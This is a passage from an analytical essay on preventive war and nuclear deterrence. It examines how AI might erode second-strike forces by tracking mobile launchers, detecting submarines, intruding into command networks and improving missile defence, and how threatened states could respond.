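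The superpowers' restraint towards China in the 1960s also does little to explain why a state protects its deterrent instead of striking first. Both were strong enough to attack, but a few Chinese bombs threatened neither superpower's deterrent, so neither had much need to protect it. American planners also expected an attack to delay China's program by only a few years. In the model's terms, L was small and f was high.

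The attacks on Iraq, Syria and Iran count against the view that states generally prefer protection. Israel almost certainly had nuclear weapons and could have relied on them to deter a nuclear-armed neighbour, but it attacked three countries instead, one of them twice. The United States, with thousands of warheads, joined the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026. A secure deterrent evidently does not stop a state from attacking when the victim can do only limited damage in return. These cases are weaker evidence about an attack on a nuclear power, for which D would be much larger.

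### Declining powers that did start wars

The political scientist Dale Copeland makes the best-known historical argument against expecting restraint. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), he argues that major wars usually begin when a militarily dominant state expects a deep and lasting decline. German leaders in 1914 thought they could still defeat Russia, but feared that by 1917 they might not be able to win a war on two fronts. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

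Copeland explains Japan's 1941 attack on the United States the same way. Trade restrictions were cutting Japan off from resources it badly needed, and its leaders expected to grow weaker, so they chose a desperate war as the lesser evil. Levy calls this an important exception to his rule about weak states. The attack fits the model if Japanese leaders thought decline would be about as bad as defeat. It is also a reason not to assume that weak states always hold back.

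Copeland thinks a declining power is more likely to attack when there are only two great powers, because it has fewer potential allies to help it later and less reason to worry that a third power will take advantage if the war weakens it. The early Cold War should therefore have been especially dangerous, because the United States was dominant but declining and faced a single rival. American restraint is a problem for a simple version of Copeland's theory, though the theory would predict the American interest in preventive war at the time.

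Other researchers have counted how often shifts in power lead to war, with very different results. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists 16 rivalries over five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war. Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent's *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, published in International Security, counts 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in the ranking of economic output for at least five years. War broke out near the time of the change in only one to four of them, and the declining power cut back its commitments in 11 to 15.

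Part of the difference comes from how the researchers chose their cases. A list of famous rivalries is likely to include many wars, while a list of changes in economic rank includes many changes that few people remember. In *Selection Bias in Qualitative Research*, Collier and Mahoney describe the danger of studying only cases with the outcome one wants to explain. The three main cases here have the opposite flaw, because nobody attacked in any of them.

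MacDonald and Parent also found that the faster a power declined, the more it cut back, whereas Levy expects rapid decline to encourage preventive war. But their evidence is more relevant to gradual economic decline than to fear of a disarming strike. A country that slips from third to fourth in economic output can still defend itself, and it can give up distant commitments but not its nuclear deterrent.

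Nuclear weapons limit what we can learn from either list. All 12 wars on the Belfer Center's list began before any state had used a nuclear weapon, and the American–Soviet rivalry is one of the four that stayed peaceful. This fits the view that fear of retaliation has changed how declining powers behave, but a single peaceful rivalry cannot prove it, particularly as the two sides had other reasons to avoid war.

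Scholars disagree about whether fear of decline was the main cause of the older wars. Lebow examined wars since 1648 in *The Past and Future of War* and concluded that rising and dominant powers fought far more often for standing than for security. Levy takes the preventive motive more seriously, but he cannot think of a war for which it was a sufficient cause.

Three cases are a small sample. Even if attack was a realistic option each time and the three decisions were independent, the absence of any attack would be compatible, at the 5% significance level, with states in that position attacking up to 63% of the time. If only the American case counts, the limit rises to 95%. The United States considered attacking several times between 1949 and 1954, but these were not independent tests, because many of the same people were weighing the same arguments.

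Chance may also have played a part. According to *War Is in the Error Term*, explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin landed on heads, and the same presumably applies to explaining peace. A different president or a worse crisis over Korea might have changed the American outcome without changing any entry in the table.

The kind of shift in power also matters. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* finds, using a formal model, that less probable but more extreme shifts are the most dangerous. The decline that American officials expected after 1949 was nearly the opposite, because they were almost certain it would happen and thought they had several years to prepare.

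## Whether protection could keep pace with AI-enabled threats

American officials in 1950 expected the Soviet arsenal to become dangerous in about four years, and they knew roughly what it would consist of. Analysts of AI disagree about the timing and nature of the threat. Fearon expects a threatened state to take countermeasures, while Hendrycks and his co-authors think a rival with a large lead in AI could field new weapons faster than anyone could respond. How soon a threat could arrive depends largely on whether the attacker has to build new hardware or only needs better software.

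### How long protection has taken

| Protection | Start | First useful result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| American bombers on alert | RAND begins its study, 1951 | A third of the strike force on fifteen-minute alert, 1960 | 9 years |
| Polaris submarines | Killian panel calls for ship-launched missiles, February 1955 | First patrol, November 1960 | Under 6 years |
| Perimeter | Work begins, 1974 | Enters service, 1985 | 11 years |
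| China's first mobile intercontinental missile | Development begins, mid-1980s | Enters service, 2006 | About 20 years |
| Chinese silo fields | Probable decision, 2015–2016 | More than 100 silos probably loaded, 2025 | About 10 years |

These times probably overstate what a frightened government would need, because U.S. Air Force headquarters put off paying for extra airfields and China was in no great hurry. Polaris, which the United States treated as urgent, was the quickest. Some measures took almost no time, such as Lin Biao's order putting China's missiles on alert in October 1969. Within days or weeks, a government can change where it keeps its weapons and who may fire them, but new missiles, submarines and bunkers take years.

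Nuclear forces are still slow to change. Even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade, according to *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper by Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. The paper describes defence planning as a match between two clocks, one for a country's own weapons programmes and one for the science and technology available to its enemies. Generous, Cook and Pruet expect AI to speed up the second clock so much that the two no longer match.

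A state's exposure also depends on when it starts working on protection. NATO announced the Pershing II deployment four years before the first missiles arrived. If the Soviet Union had waited for that announcement to begin Perimeter, and had still needed 11 years, the system would have entered service in 1990, seven years after the missiles arrived. The actual gap was two years, because the Soviet Union had started in 1974 for other reasons.

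### From software tasks to usable weapons

The best-known measure of AI progress, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks. If the trend lasted as long as Polaris took to build, the length would grow more than 500,000-fold. Extrapolating that far isn't sensible, which makes it hard to plan a warhead that will enter service in the mid-2030s.

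The growth rate of the task lengths is more certain than the lengths themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in the times recorded for humans could change the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A bigger question is whether success on these tasks carries over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths estimated from METR's chart with OpenAI and Google's published data on their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the estimated lengths were 33 times those of the tasks models could manage at OpenAI, and 41 times those at Google. METR's own tests also show that models are weak at work a computer cannot easily check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's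 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

Even so, AI already seems to be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that in 2027 a company will probably have AI good enough to replace all its human researchers. If AI progress merely stayed at double its old rate, a ten-year protection programme would face what would have been twenty years of progress at the old rate.

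A better algorithm becomes a weapon only after someone has built and tested a prototype, mass-produced it and trained crews to use it. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 showed how slow manufacturing can be. American forces fired more than 1,300 Patriot interceptors, about two years' production, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026). The manufacturer plans to raise output from about 650 a year to 2,000, but suppliers of rocket motors cannot expand as quickly. AI may help design a better motor but do little to relieve the shortage of factories that make them.

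AI could greatly shorten the earlier stages. Generous and colleagues expect the biggest change in problems whose solutions are easy to check, because a state can let AI try thousands of ideas and keep the one that works. Their examples include codebreaking and new ways to identify undersea vehicles. They also give a reason to distrust confident forecasts. At the rate of progress before 2016, computers would not have predicted protein structures as accurately as the AI system AlphaFold does until the 2070s. But as of November 2025, they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority.

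Some AI-enabled threats require little manufacturing. As Winter-Levy noted, a state could use AI to learn more from the intelligence it already collects, and its rival might get no warning.

### Tracking mobile launchers

Silos are already highly vulnerable, even without AI. CSIS modelled an attack by accurate American submarine-launched warheads and expected no Chinese silo to survive today. Even if China filled its new silo fields with armed missiles, at most two or three intercontinental missiles would survive, fewer than the 13 implied by Press's figures for older missiles. Unless China fires before the warheads land, its land-based deterrent depends mainly on launchers that an attacker cannot find.

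Sensors have improved greatly. Carnegie Corporation of New York reports that several commercial providers can take satellite images that show details as small as 25 centimetres, and others can photograph the whole planet every day at 50 centimetres. Radar satellites can see through cloud. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence Space Assets* argues that combining radar and optical images threatens mobile missiles because a launcher has to hide from both kinds of sensor at once. AI helps by sorting the images quickly enough to be useful. But a daily image is far too old for targeting, because a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can be anywhere on the roads within 40 kilometres after one hour.

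The Iran war is the best recent test of hunting hidden missiles. American and Israeli forces used AI to track hundreds of thousands of moving parts and assign targets, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). Drones circled overhead, trying to destroy the missiles before Iranian crews could fire them. After five weeks, about half of Iran's launchers were still intact, American intelligence sources told Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues, although that count may have included launchers buried by the bombing. Ynet's *US intelligence* gives an Israeli estimate that only about 25% still worked, excluding the buried ones.

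The buried launchers matter for nuclear deterrence because a nuclear missile that its crew later digs out can still destroy a city, whereas in a conventional war an attacker gains a lot by trapping a missile for a few weeks. By May, American agencies thought Iran had about 70% of its mobile launchers and had regained access to roughly 90% of its underground missile sites, the Philadelphia Inquirer reported. i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes* attributes this to decoys, tunnels and quick repairs. An attacker also cannot tell when it has destroyed every weapon if it does not know how many exist. In November the United States could still say only that Iran had between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*.

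If an attacker did as well against China as the Israeli figure suggests, 33 of China's 132 launchers for solid-fuelled intercontinental missiles would still work. The comparison is rough. Iran was an easier target in one way, because it had lost control of its airspace. FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) describes how Israeli aircraft could hit launchers as they came out of their tunnels in the shorter war of June 2025. Drones could not circle over inland China like that. But the attackers in 2026 were short of bombs that could destroy deep bunkers, so they often just sealed the entrances. A nuclear attacker would have far more destructive weapons but would need to finish in minutes, which is probably the difference that helps the defender most.

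Press and Keir Lieber, another political scientist, argued in 2006 that the United States was close to being able to disarm Russia or China with a nuclear first strike. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), they argued more generally that accurate weapons had undermined hardening and that better sensors were undermining concealment. According to the Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example*, pessimists conclude that only the largest and most sophisticated arsenals will remain survivable. CSIS's silo model supports Lieber and Press's argument about hardening, but the Iran war gives less support to their argument about concealment.

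Edward Geist, the RAND researcher whom Fearon cites, reached the opposite conclusion about concealment in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023). The attacker relies on sensor fusion, which combines data from many sensors into one picture. Geist argues that deception can defeat sensor fusion, because the defender can feed the sensors false evidence and use AI to work out which false evidence the attacker will believe.

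Large numbers of decoys protect launchers by exhausting the attacker's weapons. Suppose a state has 100 launchers, and its rival's AI recognises 95% of them but also mistakes 10% of decoys for launchers. Suppose also that every warhead destroys its target. With 100 decoys, the attacker has 105 apparent targets and can destroy 95 launchers by hitting them all. With 5,000 decoys, it has 595 apparent targets. If it can spare only 200 warheads, it will destroy about 32 launchers on average, leaving 68. But an attacker with 595 warheads would still destroy 95, so a state facing a very large arsenal also needs better deception to reduce the share of launchers the AI recognises.

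Decoys, netting and small bunkers are cheap compared with satellites, and a state could probably add many of them within a year or two. 38 North's *Eight Lessons for North Korea’s Nuclear and Missile Forces* (2026) predicts that North Korea, having watched the war, will do this and build more launchers. North Korea might also move its missiles out of their bases earlier in a crisis, which the United States or South Korea could see as escalation. The American military has a similar problem in the Pacific. In *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, Wermeling (2026) considers it an open question whether the military's new mobile launchers would survive against Chinese forces, and thinks interfering with Chinese surveillance may be crucial.

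Decoys don't help if the real launchers are in known garages when the attack comes. A blogger writing as pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep their mobile missiles in garrisons in peacetime, so a surprise attacker would not have to track them. Both countries could fix this within days by keeping some launchers on the road, but this would lead to accidents, wear and, in China's case, looser control over its warheads.

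### Finding submarines

There is much less public evidence about submarines, and none of it shows that AI can find them reliably. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could report passing submarines. AI could also plan searches and recognise faint signals. The US Office of Naval Research has tried to collect ocean data and train AI to track submarines better than people can.

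Physics limits how much AI can improve the detection of submarines by sound. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, note that only so much usable information, such as engine noise, gets through churning seawater. Better software can extract more from a weak signal but cannot recover one that never reached the microphone. Other methods, such as using satellites to look for a submarine's wake on the surface, might avoid this problem, but nobody outside government can say how well they work.

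An attacker also has to hit what it finds. Suppose a nuclear warhead destroys any submarine within 5 kilometres and takes half an hour to arrive. In that time a submarine moving at 10 knots can travel about 9 kilometres, so an attacker that knows its exact position at launch still needs at least four warheads to cover the area it could have reached. If the last sighting was an hour before launch, the attacker needs more than 30. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay that otherwise expects AI to weaken nuclear deterrence, describes this as a severe constraint, especially for China, which has roughly 600 warheads. An attacker could avoid the problem by keeping its own submarine or an underwater drone close behind every target, but it would then have to build a large fleet and keep it undetected.

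Some countermeasures take weeks and others take years. Within weeks, a navy can send more submarines to sea, change their routes, or jam and destroy sensors. Keeping submarines in protected home waters, as the Soviet navy did, avoids the narrow passages, but only if the missiles have enough range. China's JL-3 lacks that range, so China would need a new missile, and probably several years, to do this fully. Quieter submarines take longest, if the 11 years for the first Columbia-class boat are typical.

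A seabed network or drone fleet would also take years to build and would be hard to hide completely. A threat could emerge faster if a navy suddenly got better at analysing recordings it already has. The targeted country could not replace its submarines in time, so its best protection would be to change how it operates them.

### Getting into command networks

Malware can be made without a factory, so an attack on nuclear command networks could become possible more suddenly than the other kinds of attack. Goldstein and Salib think AI might find a way into the systems that carry launch orders. They consider the weapons themselves a poor target because the weapons are not connected to a network and use fairly simple technology.

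The essay on the second strike predicts that an attack on communications would delay retaliation but not permanently prevent it. Nuclear command systems have spare personnel and several ways to send an order, so killing leaders and disabling the internet would not block every order. But a delay of minutes or hours could let the attacker hunt for missiles and submarines it had missed. That would ease the hardest requirement of a disarming strike, that everything has to happen at once.

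Some protection is cheap and quick. Besides the isolated networks and paper codes on Fearon's list, a state can use its own AI to look for flaws before an enemy finds them. It could also let more people order a launch, which Goldstein and Salib suggest the United States might do if it came to think that relying on the president alone was too risky. This change could take effect almost immediately and cost very little, but it carries the increased risk of an accidental launch that Winter-Levy warned about.

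Goldstein and Salib also describe a more extreme measure, a system that launches automatically unless someone regularly sends it a coded order to wait. With such a system, a long enough communications failure could start a nuclear war by itself. Perimeter, by contrast, stayed inactive unless leaders had switched it on.

Analysts disagree about whether any government would go that far. AI Frontiers thinks leaders will not give up the most important decision of their lives. It notes that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 to keep nuclear launches under human control, and that none of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI proposals concerned nuclear decisions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* is less confident about weaker states that are losing ground. These views can be reconciled if, as *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* predicts,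 states take fewer dangerous risks with AI the more they trust their second strike. The Chinese requests are then weaker evidence of what China would do if its leaders thought an AI-enabled attack could disarm them. But Soviet leaders rejected a fully automatic mode for Perimeter even when they feared decapitation, which is some reason to expect restraint.

### Improving missile defence

The United States has 44 interceptors against intercontinental missiles, and pimpale gives each a 55% chance of hitting. If American crews fired four at each warhead, they would have a 96% chance of stopping each one but could engage only 11 warheads. Their chance of stopping all 11 would be about 63%, assuming that the misses were independent and the enemy used no decoys.

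Pimpale thinks AI could make much larger defences affordable by lowering manufacturing costs. The proposal includes thousands of cheap ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 in space. But the essay on the second strike estimates that a space-based defence would need more than 1,600 interceptors to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile, because at any moment most of them would be over the wrong part of the planet. At that rate, 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 such missiles launched together, and far fewer modern missiles, which climb faster.

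Sixty is well below the 400 intercontinental missiles that the Pentagon says China has, so even this enormous system could not stop a full Chinese attack. It might stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike, which is the use pimpale has in mind. A state that can keep a few hundred missiles safe from a first strike therefore has less reason to fear the system.

The threatened state would probably have time to respond. The Trump administration estimates that Golden Dome, its planned national missile shield, will take three years to build, which the essay calls generous. China has expanded its nuclear stockpile quickly before. A plutonium shortage might slow another expansion, but China could still add decoys, which need no plutonium. It could also launch many missiles from one small area, so that only a fraction of the orbiting interceptors would be in range. If AI made interceptors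 very cheap, it might make missiles and decoys cheaper too, but only for a state with comparable AI and factories.

### Buying time without comparable AI

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons will mostly give a state time to improve its AI and its second strike. As long as the leading state is unsure that a first strike would work, it will wait. The threatened state can use the delay to protect its forces further, which makes the leading state less certain and prolongs the delay. This works only if each round of protection is good enough against the next round of weapons, and according to the essay, a state without comparable AI probably cannot sustain that.

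On this view, arsenal size is a poor guide to which countries are safest. China has far fewer warheads than Russia, but it can use its own AI to design countermeasures, run its factories and advise its leaders. According to the essay, the United States would therefore probably fail to undermine China's deterrent. Russia has a large and varied arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI. The essay predicts that it will lose influence until it is vulnerable to political collapse, as the Soviet Union was. Smaller nuclear powers have fewer weapons to find and depend more on trade with the leading states.

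The argument about China is more convincing than the one about Russia. North Korea shows that a weak economy does not by itself stop a missile from working. Goldstein and Salib think that a nuclear power that lost an AI race could still protect its territory, though it might lose proxy wars and much of its influence abroad. Russia could also buy or receive AI from China. The essay is more convincing about the longer run, because a state that cannot analyse new threats may not know which of its defences have stopped working.

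Generous and colleagues propose a hedge for that situation. They are not sure that any credible change to existing forces would protect against weaknesses that AI might find, so they suggest preparing several very different ways to retaliate. An attacker would have to defeat all of them at once, and the defender would not have to guess which one was in danger. The United States developed some such options in the past but chose not to deploy them. Generous and colleagues acknowledge that this approach could start a destabilising arms race. It also requires money and weapons expertise that a small nuclear power may not have.

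### Gradual erosion or a sudden breakthrough

In the three historical cases, threats grew slowly enough for states to respond, even when they responded late. In a counterfactual from the essay on the second strike, the United States acquires a complete force of intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, while the Soviet Union still relies on bombers and has no nuclear submarine. Washington would have been strongly tempted to strike before Moscow could adapt, and Moscow might have attacked before the American missiles were ready.

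AI could erode deterrents at roughly the historical pace if each improvement in sensors or interceptors still had to be tested and manufactured. A threatened state could then add decoys within a year, launchers over the next few years and submarines over the following decade. After a sudden breakthrough, however, several kinds of protection might fail together before the state could replace any of them. Analysts have been too slow to see such changes before. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) lists North Korea's hydrogen bomb and several Chinese weapons among the developments that arrived sooner than most American groups had expected.

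Several kinds of evidence would help to tell the two apart:

| Evidence | If erosion is gradual | If a breakthrough is under way |
|---|---|---|
| AI in real research work | Much weaker than on tasks with checkable answers | Catches up, including in choosing what to research |
| Time from a weapon's design to its deployment | Still years | Falls to months |
| Production of interceptors, satellites and undersea drones | Grows with new factories | Jumps without a long period of construction |
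| Hunts for mobile launchers in war | Many launchers survive for weeks | Nearly all are destroyed within hours |
| Behaviour of threatened states | More decoys, launchers and silos over several years | Launchers leave their garrisons and more officers receive launch authority within weeks |

Most of the public evidence from late 2026 fits gradual erosion. Iran kept many of its launchers, American interceptor production is rising slowly, and AI performs much worse in ordinary research work than on METR's tasks. The strongest evidence against gradual erosion is METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed. The estimate concerns AI development rather than weapons, so it could be an early sign of a breakthrough that has not yet reached armed forces.

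Foreign governments would find that estimate hard to check. METR had unusual access to Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Other states would have to rely on spies or guess. AI Frontiers notes that Americans in the 1950s wrongly believed in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. They could at least count bombers and missiles once they had good pictures. Data centres can also be counted, but the count would not show what the AI inside them can do.

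A threatened state's behaviour is ambiguous for the same reason. If China suddenly moved its launchers out of their garrisons, it might have discovered a real American breakthrough or believed a false report of one. Leaders may also overrate their own AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a common pattern in which people trust a new technology too much at first and too little once it has improved. An attacker could therefore strike because it wrongly believed its AI had found every launcher, while a defender could ignore a system that had recently become good enough to find them.

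Software-based threats might produce none of the evidence in the table, so a government that waited for proof before protecting itself could act too late. It would do better to start early on measures that do not depend on knowing the specific threat, such as keeping more launchers and submarines away from their bases and maintaining several independent ways to send a launch order.
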